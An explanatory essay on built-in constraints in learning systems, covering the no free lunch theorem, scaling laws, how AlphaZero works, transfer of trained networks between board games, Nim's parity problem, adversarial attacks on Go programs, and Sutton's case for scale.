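# Does Real-World Complexity Require Learning Systems with Few Built-In Constraints? AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the Limits of Transfer

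## What it means to build constraints into a learning system

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Most current systems use a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the formula's outputs fit the examples. The aim is generalisation, which means producing good outputs for cases that were not among the examples.

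DeepMind built two of the most famous neural-network systems, AlphaZero and AlphaFold. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Each is excellent at one class of problem and almost useless outside it. By contrast, developers trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict nearly every sort of text, and people now use the same model to write software and draft letters.

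Researchers disagree about the lesson of this contrast. Some think the real world is too complex for designers to describe in advance, so a capable system needs scale (a lot of compute, data and parameters) and as few built-in constraints as possible. Others credit the success of systems like AlphaFold to the structure their designers put in. A third group emphasises where the training data come from, and favours a system's own experience over human records. Here, a "built-in constraint" (technically, an inductive bias) is anything the designers fix that makes a system prefer some solutions over others before it sees any data. The term doesn't cover rules about behaviour, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a crime.

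### Why a learner with no constraints is impossible

Examples alone never determine a rule. A program might be given five points that lie exactly on a straight line and asked for the height of the curve somewhere between two of them. The line fits all five points, but so do infinitely many wigglier curves that take different values in between. Because all these curves fit the data equally well, the program needs some other basis for choosing one. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm rank one solution above another independently of the observed data. It may be a prior probability, a penalty on complicated answers, or the architecture of the network.

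A small example shows how poorly a learning system can generalize without a built-in constraint. Suppose each object has three yes-or-no properties, which makes eight possible objects, and the training data label six of them. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, any guess gets one of the two labels right on average, so fitting the six known labels perfectly doesn't help the system predict the rest.

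The no free lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that, averaged over all possible two-label problems, every learner scores 50% on examples outside its training data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies this result to cross-validation, the standard way to choose among algorithms, in which researchers hold back some data, test each candidate on it and keep the best. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst, does equally well over all possible problems. Wolpert argues that scientists' near-universal refusal to use it amounts to an assumption about which problems the world contains, one that nobody has managed to write down formally.

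The theorem therefore implies that every learning system must have some constraints. The remaining dispute is about how many to build in, what kind, and how specific they should be to one domain.

The theorem doesn't show that no general-purpose learner can exist and that each field needs its own, though people often draw that conclusion, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes. The theorem averages over every conceivable problem with equal weight, and nearly all of those problems are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. Among strings of length *n*, the share with a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than 0.2% can be shortened by ten bits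 or more. Real datasets compress by far more than that, so they belong to a tiny and unusual fraction of possible datasets. A single flexible learner that favors simple solutions might therefore work in many fields. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, reaches a similar conclusion about search problems. The theorem for search holds only if the set of problems stays the same however one shuffles the values among the inputs, and practical problem classes are unlikely to have that property.

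Wolpert replies that showing the real distribution of problems is uneven does not show which algorithm suits it. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the problems people actually give it, and arguments from algorithmic complexity assume this match by choosing a prior that favours simplicity. His logic seems correct, which leaves the matter to experiment, where the preference for simplicity does well but not everywhere. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the activation function, a small standard component of neural networks, with versions optimised for each dataset. On image classification, the optimised versions were nearly identical to the standard ones and gained very little. On 16 tabular datasets (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method, and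 the optimised functions closed the gap by letting the networks fit more complex solutions. The preference for simplicity is therefore also a constraint, though a very broad one.

### Marcus's four ingredients

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a vocabulary for sorting constraints. Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables:

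cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a chess program, *a* includes the procedure that updates the weights and any procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. The eight-by-eight grid of pieces used to describe a position is part of *r*, and Marcus also puts built-in rules of the game in this category. *k* includes facts about good play that a programmer typed in, such as that a queen is worth more than a rook, and *e* is the games the program plays.

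A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and shrink *a* to something minimal, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus takes the no free lunch theorem to show that *a* can never be zero, and credits a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat with showing the same for *r*. Only *k* could in principle vanish. Marcus adds that nearly every AI system contains innate machinery that its builders do not describe as such: the number of layers, the meaning of the inputs and outputs, the learning rate, the order of the training examples. (Marcus's own use of the scheme is to argue that AlphaZero had much more built in than its developers' phrase "tabula rasa" suggests.)

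The scheme counts data as experience but has no separate categories for compute and the number of parameters. This gap matters here because advocates of scale want more of all three.

### A worked example on a Go board

A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, so a position can be written as 361 numbers, with 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point. A layer of a neural network turns these into 361 new numbers, each a weighted sum of old ones.

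The least constrained choice is a fully connected layer, in which every new number depends on every old one. This layer needs 361 × 361 = 130,321 weights. Battaglia and colleagues call its inductive bias very weak, because any point can interact with any other and nothing learned about one part of the board carries over to another.

A convolutional layer has two built-in assumptions. The first, locality, is that each new number depends only on the matching point and its immediate neighbours, a 3 × 3 patch. This leaves 3,025 of the 130,321 connections, allowing for smaller patches at the edge of the board. The second is that the same local pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, so every patch shares one set of weights. This cuts the number of separate weights from 3,025 to 9, about 14,500 times fewer than the original 130,321. The reduction is by the same factor when designers use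 many such filters side by side, as they do in practice.

This constraint mainly reduces the amount of training data the network needs. A lone white stone with black stones on three sides is one move from capture almost anywhere on the board. A fully connected layer uses separate weights to detect this pattern at each location, so training has to supply examples for each one. A convolution uses the same nine weights everywhere, so every patch of every board position helps train them. The convolutional layer is also equivariant, which means that when the pattern shifts, the output shifts with it.

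The harm a constraint does depends on how false its assumptions are, and those of convolution are somewhat false in Go. One is that a pattern can be treated the same way anywhere on the board. But a stone in the middle has four adjacent points, one on the edge has three and one in the corner has two, so identical shapes are easier to capture near the edge. Marcus notes this, along with the effect of other groups of stones nearby, and still expects that AlphaZero could not do as well on similar training without convolution or a substitute for it. The other assumption, that nearby stones matter most, also fails at times. A chase called a ladder can run diagonally across the whole board, and its outcome may depend on a single stone fifteen points away. Designers compensate by stacking layers. Each extra 3 × 3 layer extends the reach by one point, so it takes 18 of them before a stone on one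 edge can affect the output at the opposite edge. Where there is no such remedy, a false constraint does lasting damage because the network cannot represent the right answer, however much data it is trained on.

A network can still generalise when its built-in assumptions fit the data badly. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged the columns into images, and trained convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so the networks' assumption of locality is wrong, yet the networks provably generalised. This is good evidence that convolutional networks have a broad preference for simplicity as well as their assumptions about images. It doesn't show that they are the best tool for tables, and the results of Teney and colleagues suggest that standard networks often are not.

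A designer can also state an assumption as a preference and let the data overrule it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, as against a hard restriction. Wilson's running example fits a curve with a polynomial of high degree, choosing the weights *w* to minimise

loss = (misfit to the data) + Σ γ^j × w_j², with γ > 1

where *w_j* multiplies the *j*-th power of the input. With γ = 2, a weight on the tenth power costs 1,024 times as much as the same weight on the constant term, so the fit uses high powers only when the data insist on them. Wilson compared a 2nd-degree polynomial, a plain 15th-degree one and a 15th-degree one with this kind of penalty, on three problems of differing complexity and with varying amounts of data. The penalised version matched or beat the other two throughout.

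On the Go board, a soft convolution would keep all 130,321 weights but add a penalty for any link between distant points and for any difference between weights that an ordinary convolution would force to be equal. Wilson cites experiments with a more practical version of the same idea. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, the soft preference worked about as well as hard-wired symmetry after training on very little data. It did much better than hard-wired symmetry where the symmetry was only approximate or absent. However, a soft constraint reduces the number of examples needed but not the number of weights, so the network takes as much computation to run as the unconstrained one.

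### Scaling laws

How much a constraint is worth may change as systems grow, and the usual tool for studying this is the scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its resources increase. In the simplest form,

L = A × C^(−g)

where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute spent on training, and *A* and *g* are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. *A* sets its height and *g* its steepness. The paper that made the compute version famous is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Jared Kaplan and colleagues; its plots, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show the error of language models falling as a power law in compute, in data and in parameters.

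The smaller the exponent *g*, the more compute it takes to reduce the error by a given fraction. If *g* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

Built-in structure could change either constant in the formula. If a constraint lowers *A* and leaves *g* unchanged, the two systems' lines are parallel, and the constrained system needs the same fraction of the other system's compute to reach any given error. If the constrained system instead starts with half the error but improves more slowly, with *g* = 0.05 against 0.10, the lines cross at 2^20 units of compute, and beyond that point the constrained system has the higher error. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured error against the amount of training data in several fields and found that better architectures shifted the height of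 the line but never its slope. Researchers have since run similar comparisons on networks with built-in symmetry.

Some error is irreducible because the data are partly random. A pure power law falls towards zero, so a fuller formula adds a constant floor E, giving L = E + A × C^(−g). A false hard constraint raises the floor for a system built with it. Nobody knows where the floor lies for language. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists this among the drawbacks of judging models by their prediction error, and adds that small reductions in error near the floor may correspond to large gains in ability.

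### Three things that people call general

Much of the quarrel over AlphaZero comes from using "general" for different objects.

A trained network is general if it does well on tasks it was not trained for, with little or no retraining. This ability is called transfer, and AlphaZero's networks have very little of it. Marcus points out that each network can play only one game on one size of board, and could not switch to trying to lose at Go.

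A training algorithm is general if someone can run it afresh on a new problem without redesigning it. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) uses AlphaZero as its model case. AlphaZero's developers removed the Go-specific parts of an earlier program, and the resulting algorithm got better at Go and also learned chess and shogi. Programs that learn Atari video games by trial and error usually rely on hand-made aids, such as clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping steadies training but can change the goal. If all the rewards exceed 1, clipping makes them equal, so the program learns to collect rewards often rather than to collect large ones. Hessel and colleagues replaced such aids with components that adapt during training. Results on the 57 Atari games stayed competitive, with some losses and some gains. On 28 simulated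 control tasks, with no further tuning, the adaptive system did much better than the one with the Atari aids. Removing constraints thus made the algorithm effective on a wider range of tasks, though each new task still needed its own training run.

In its broadest use, the word "general" describes a recipe that combines a large model, very varied data and an objective that keeps improving results as scale grows, while leaving most of the details open. OpenAI describes its version as building a big computer, training a model to predict a huge unstructured dataset, and then using further techniques to draw out particular abilities. It reports that the average prediction error on its main test set, its own code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8, and that abilities nobody had targeted appeared along the way. Unlike AlphaZero's algorithm, this recipe is supposed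 to produce a trained network that is itself general. The recipe still has inductive biases, in the choice of data and objective as much as in the architecture.

None of these senses requires success on every conceivable problem, which the no free lunch theorem rules out. Leading researchers still confuse generality with this kind of universal success. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a 2026 paper in which LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and several co-authors cite the theorem against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already objected that such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. On the theorem itself, Hassabis has the stronger argument, because a learner can fail on almost all possible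 problems and still handle nearly all of those anyone will ever meet.

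## How AlphaZero works and why each trained network plays one game

AlphaZero combines a neural network that scores a position with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. DeepMind developed it from two Go programs. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi.

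Programs combined search with evaluation long before AlphaZero. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020) traces the combination to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design. But people wrote the evaluation in those programs. Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016, added up hand-designed features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and its search used many chess-specific rules about which moves to skip. AlphaZero has no such features or rules.

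### The network and the search

The network takes a position *s* and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here *p* is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v* is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move (−1 is a loss, 0 a draw, 1 a win). Before training, the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to build a tree of positions, adding one at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position, and the program includes the resulting *v* in the running average of every move on the path, switching the sign for the opponent's moves.

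At each position on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

*n* is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, *Q* is their average result, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. *N* is the total number of simulations over all moves from the position, and the constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The 2017 preprint describes the rule only in words, but *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) and *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) give the formula for their own versions of AlphaZero. *Impartial Games* reports that *c* = 1.5 gave satisfactory results in ELF OpenGo, a public reimplementation for Go.

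Suppose that c is 1.5 and that 99 simulations have gone through a position, all of them to two moves. Move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.6 and 80 visits. Move B has Q = 0.05, P = 0.3 and 19 visits. The square root of 99 is about 9.95, so the scores are

A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 9.95 / 81 = 0.21

B: 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 9.95 / 20 = 0.27

The next simulation goes to B. A has the better average and the higher probability, but B has had few visits for a move with a probability of 0.3. If B's average stays at 0.05, B gets nine simulations in a row before A's score is higher again. B gets more if its average rises.

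With the same formula, the search can miss a good move. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, its score after 800 simulations of other moves is about 0.04, so the search never tries it as long as some other move averages better than that.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it visited most often in its search. It evaluates a move by averaging its evaluations of the positions that follow, whereas older chess programs assume the best reply at every step. Silver and colleagues think the older method suits neural networks badly because the largest error in the tree tends to reach the top, while errors in an average partly cancel. AlphaZero also searched far fewer positions than its rivals, about 80,000 a second in chess compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

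### Self-play and the loss

All the training data come from games that the program plays against itself. At every turn it runs 800 simulations and then picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. It also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree, so that unlikely moves get an occasional try. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and, once the game is over, the result *z* for the player who was to move. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

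l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result, and −π · log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit shares. The term c‖θ‖² penalises large weights, which is a soft constraint of the kind Wilson describes. (This *c* is not the constant in the search rule.)

After the hundredth simulation in the position above, A has 80 visits and B has 20. If the player to move went on to win and the network's forecast was v = 0.1, the value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is −(0.8 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.3) = 0.65. Its minimum would be 0.50, if the network gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, so training pushes the network towards those probabilities.

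This makes a loop in which the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, the network learns to produce those moves without searching, and the next search starts from a better network. The loop works only if the search improves on the network, and in some games it doesn't.

### Training scale and results

For each game, DeepMind trained the network for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions. The training times in the 2017 preprint are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. Each match had 100 games, with one minute per move.

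| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed account, includes a longer chess match against Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

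These results are now out of date. According to Zhou and Riis, by August 2021 Stockfish 14 was rated 3555 on popular rating lists, 180 points above the Stockfish version that played in the 2017 match. Stockfish 14 combines a traditional search with a neural network for evaluation, so it kept many of the hand-designed components that AlphaZero did not use.

### What the designers supplied

The phrase "tabula rasa", which DeepMind used for AlphaZero, refers to knowledge of how to play well. The designers did supply a good deal else:

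- The exact rules of the game. The search uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to recognise the end of a game. (MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learns a substitute for this.)
- An encoding of the board. The input is a stack of grids called planes, each marking one kind of fact, such as which squares hold the player's own knights. The planes cover the last eight positions, and in chess some of them record castling rights and repetitions. Go takes 17 planes, chess 119 and shogi 362.
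- An encoding of the moves. In chess this is 73 ways of leaving each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 outputs. Shogi has 11,259 outputs and Go has 362, one for each point and one for passing.
- A final score of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of every game. Games of chess and shogi that run too long count as draws.
- The tree search, with its selection rule and its averaging. The amount of noise depends on the typical number of legal moves in each game.
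- Convolutional layers, which match the grid of the board.

Silver and colleagues list most of these and say that AlphaZero used no other domain knowledge. Some seem to have mattered little. When DeepMind replaced the structured encoding of moves in chess and shogi with a plain list, AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly and the final result was almost identical.

Convolution suits Go much better than chess. It assumes that a pattern's location on the board doesn't matter and that nearby squares matter most. Neither assumption holds very well in chess, where a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still reached superhuman strength in chess within hours, which suggests that a deep network and plenty of data can make up for a constraint that fits only roughly.

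AlphaZero also has fewer constraints than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of every position and randomly rotated or reflected positions before the network evaluated them. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so DeepMind dropped both techniques for all three games. It also dropped the tuning of search settings for each game and the requirement that a new network win 55% of games against the old one before replacing it.

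AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 without exploiting the symmetry of the Go board. The match is weak evidence that exploiting symmetry was unnecessary, because several things had changed at once and the opponent was an early version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer, but did not do the same with AlphaZero.

### Why the weights do not carry over

DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, each starting from random weights. The three instances have the same algorithm and almost the same settings, but none can use what another has learned.

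The most obvious obstacle to using a trained Go network for chess is the format of its inputs and outputs. Each filter in its first layer spans 17 planes, while those in the chess network span 119, so the weights do not fit. The Go network also has only 362 outputs for move probabilities, and chess needs 4,672. It cannot even play Go on a smaller board. Fujita explains that convolutional layers accept a grid of any size, but in AlphaZero they lead into fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every point. A 9 × 9 board supplies 81 numbers per plane to a layer that needs 361.

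Engineers can remove these obstacles. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, instead uses layers that average over the whole board, and a single network plays on every size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19.

The learned weights are a harder problem, because *v* estimates the result under one set of rules. In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In Misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. The two games have the same board, stones and legal moves, so a network trained on one runs unchanged on the other, but the positions it has learned to score as wins will often be losses.

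### Transfer between boards, variants and games

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) removed the format obstacles and measured how well what a network had learned transferred between games. Their networks had no fully connected layers before the move outputs, so they could run on boards of any size. The games came from Ludii, a library that describes more than 500 board games in a common language, which let the researchers match planes by meaning. For example, the plane for a player's stones in Hex corresponds to the plane for that player's stones in Go. Where games had several kinds of piece, the researchers matched pieces with the same name or, failing that, the most similar rules. They then copied the weights across.

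Each network trained for 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers then tested it on a different variant, with no further training, against a network trained on that variant. Transfer between board sizes often worked. Networks from small boards frequently won more than half their games on larger ones, and in some cases all of them. Games on small boards are quicker, so these networks had also completed more training in their 20 hours. Networks moved from large boards to small ones mostly won less than half their games, though their share was often well above zero. When the board's shape or the winning condition changed, the transferred network won a noticeable share of games in only a few cases.

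When networks were transferred between different games, their win rate was close to 0% in most cases. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a form of shogi on a small board, which beat one trained on full shogi in 97% of games. Networks trained on other shogi variants won between 20% and 50% of games at Hasami Shogi, and several trained on games about completing a line won over 30% at Connect 6, a related game. Some of what the networks learned therefore carried over, but only to closely related games.

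After another 20 hours of training on the new game, many of the transferred networks scored about 50% against networks trained only on that game, so the earlier training had neither helped nor hurt them. Many others scored higher, especially in the line-completion games. These gains don't show that transfer saves computing power overall, because the transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20.

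Earlier training sometimes did lasting damage. Networks that started on Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count, and moved to ordinary Hex often won far fewer than half their games even after the extra 20 hours of training. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two games' rules for connecting are too different. Another possible reason is that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, so the network's value estimates start out badly wrong.

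An alternative is to train one network on several games from the start. Fujita did this with AlphaViT, which replaces AlphaZero's convolutional body with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer can take inputs of varying length, and AlphaViT's input includes a label for the game. A single network learned Connect 4, Gomoku (five in a row) and Othello together, all on their larger boards. The table compares its Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, with those of AlphaZero networks that Fujita trained separately for each game and board.

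| Game and board | Separate AlphaZero networks | One AlphaViT network |
|---|---|---|
| Connect 4, 7 × 6 | 2114 | 1950 |
| Gomoku, 9 × 9 | 2038 | 2024 |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | 1996 | 1910 |
| Connect 4, 5 × 4 (not in AlphaViT's training) | 1769 | 1402 |
| Gomoku, 6 × 6 (not in AlphaViT's training) | 1807 | 1656 |
| Othello, 6 × 6 (not in AlphaViT's training) | 2034 | 1090 |

On the boards it had trained on, the shared network came fairly close to AlphaZero. It trailed by 164 points in Connect 4, which corresponds to an expected score of about 28% against AlphaZero, and by 14 points in Gomoku, which corresponds to 48%. It used 11.2 million parameters, compared with 7.1 million for each AlphaZero network. Fujita attributes AlphaZero's efficiency to how well convolution suits a single board game.

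The shared network did much worse on small boards. In 6 × 6 Othello it was weaker than a simple program, rated 1363, that scores positions with a hand-made table. A version of AlphaViT trained only on 8 × 8 Othello reached 1819 on the same small board, so training on three games seems to have made transfer to a smaller board worse. Fujita ran everything on home-built computers with consumer graphics cards, and a larger network trained on far more games might do better. The experiment shows that a network can play several games with one set of weights if its training covers all of them.

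### Nim and the problem of parity

AlphaZero's method fails on some games even when the network trains on exactly the game it will play. The best-studied example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Mathematicians solved Nim in 1901. The method is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every count is even.

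Parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn because partial information is useless for working it out. Someone who can't see one corner of a Go board can still have a fair idea of who is ahead, but if one heap in Nim is hidden, the other heaps may give no information about who is winning. A network can therefore start improving at Go by learning a few useful patterns, but it can't start that way in Nim.

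Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with starting heap sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. Since Nim is solved, they could check every evaluation against the correct result. With five heaps, the value network reached 90% accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones. With six heaps it reached a little over 60%, and with seven it stayed around 50%, which is chance. The network's moves with seven heaps were also almost no better than random.

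With seven heaps, neither the search nor the network was good enough to improve the other. The search needs decent evaluations to find better moves, and the network needs the results of decent play to learn evaluations. The training losses still fell because the network was fitting its targets, but those targets came from poor play.

The failure on seven heaps is striking because that game has only 645,120 positions, few enough for a computer to store the right answer to each in a table. However, the program used a modest recurrent network (one that reads its input in sequence) in place of AlphaZero's convolutional one, and ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move, so the results don't prove that DeepMind's resources would fail on seven heaps. They do show that the difficulty grows very quickly with size, even though a few lines of code with the right rule built in can play the game perfectly.

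Zhou and Riis use the example to distinguish two kinds of mastery. A "champion" wins from the normal starting position, if necessary by steering the game towards positions it can play well, while an "expert" finds the best move in any legal position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the large heap, after which every game runs the same way, one counter at a time. A program can become champion of this game by memorising that first move, yet be unable to evaluate most of the game's positions, because that requires computing parity.

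Self-play rewards programs that win games, and in chess the search usually makes up for the network's weaknesses. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%, but the search found the right move almost at once. In another position, from a real game, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions, because the network's probabilities had directed the search to other moves. The older style of chess search usually finds such a mate almost instantly.

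### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs have gaps of this kind too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, the long diagonal chases that beginners learn early. KataGo's developer, David Wu, dealt with this known weakness by building in a hand-made input that marks which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

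In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for unknown weaknesses in KataGo. They trained an adversary with an AlphaZero-style method. The main change was that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could therefore learn any strategy that beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

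Training their first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost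 72% of 50 games.

More search helps only slowly here, probably because the errors do not cancel. Averaging reduces error when the network overestimates some positions and underestimates others, but the network overestimates nearly every position that contains the ring.

The adversary plays Go so badly that most amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

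In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped working. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. Wu had raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. A new adversary still won 65% of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another adversary won 91% at 512 positions per move with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. After Wu added examples of both attacks to the training, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary,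 which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

Their next defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. The final KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries, but it lost 42% of games to the ninth when searching 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary from outside the arms race, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the defence was partly effective. All of these attacks used rings. To a human, they look like small variations on one idea, and someone who has seen one can deal with the rest.

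The remaining defence bears most directly on built-in constraints. Wu had suggested that convolution might cause the weakness. A convolutional network may learn to check whether a group of stones is safe by passing information between neighbouring points, and this could fail when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network, using only its own self-play games. It was slower to train and weaker for the same amount of search, which is some evidence that convolution helps in Go. They estimated that it still reached the level of top humans with enough search, and it won two of three games against professionals.

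The transformer version of KataGo had the same weakness. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move. The original adversary, trained only against a convolutional KataGo, won 2.5% without adaptation when the transformer searched 512 positions per move, although this adversary plays too badly to win by ordinary means. Removing convolution therefore made the program less efficient and did not correct its misjudgment of rings. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer might do better.

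They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program whose only opponent shares its blind spot rarely meets a position that would expose it, so it doesn't get the data needed to correct it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate new attacks with less compute. In their arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

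## The case for scale with few built-in constraints

DeepMind built less knowledge into AlphaZero than into the original AlphaGo, yet AlphaZero plays Go better and also plays chess and shogi. Advocates of scale think most lasting progress in AI has come this way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin.

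### The historical argument

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Researchers usually plan as though their compute were fixed, which makes adding their own knowledge of the problem one of the few ways to improve results. This works for the length of a typical project, but over a slightly longer period, a simpler method that can use the extra compute overtakes theirs.

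Sutton gives four examples. In chess, most researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Programmers first used special features of the game to avoid searching, and had much greater success once they combined large-scale search with self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which estimate statistically which words most likely produced a recording. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and researchers have since replaced them with neural networks.

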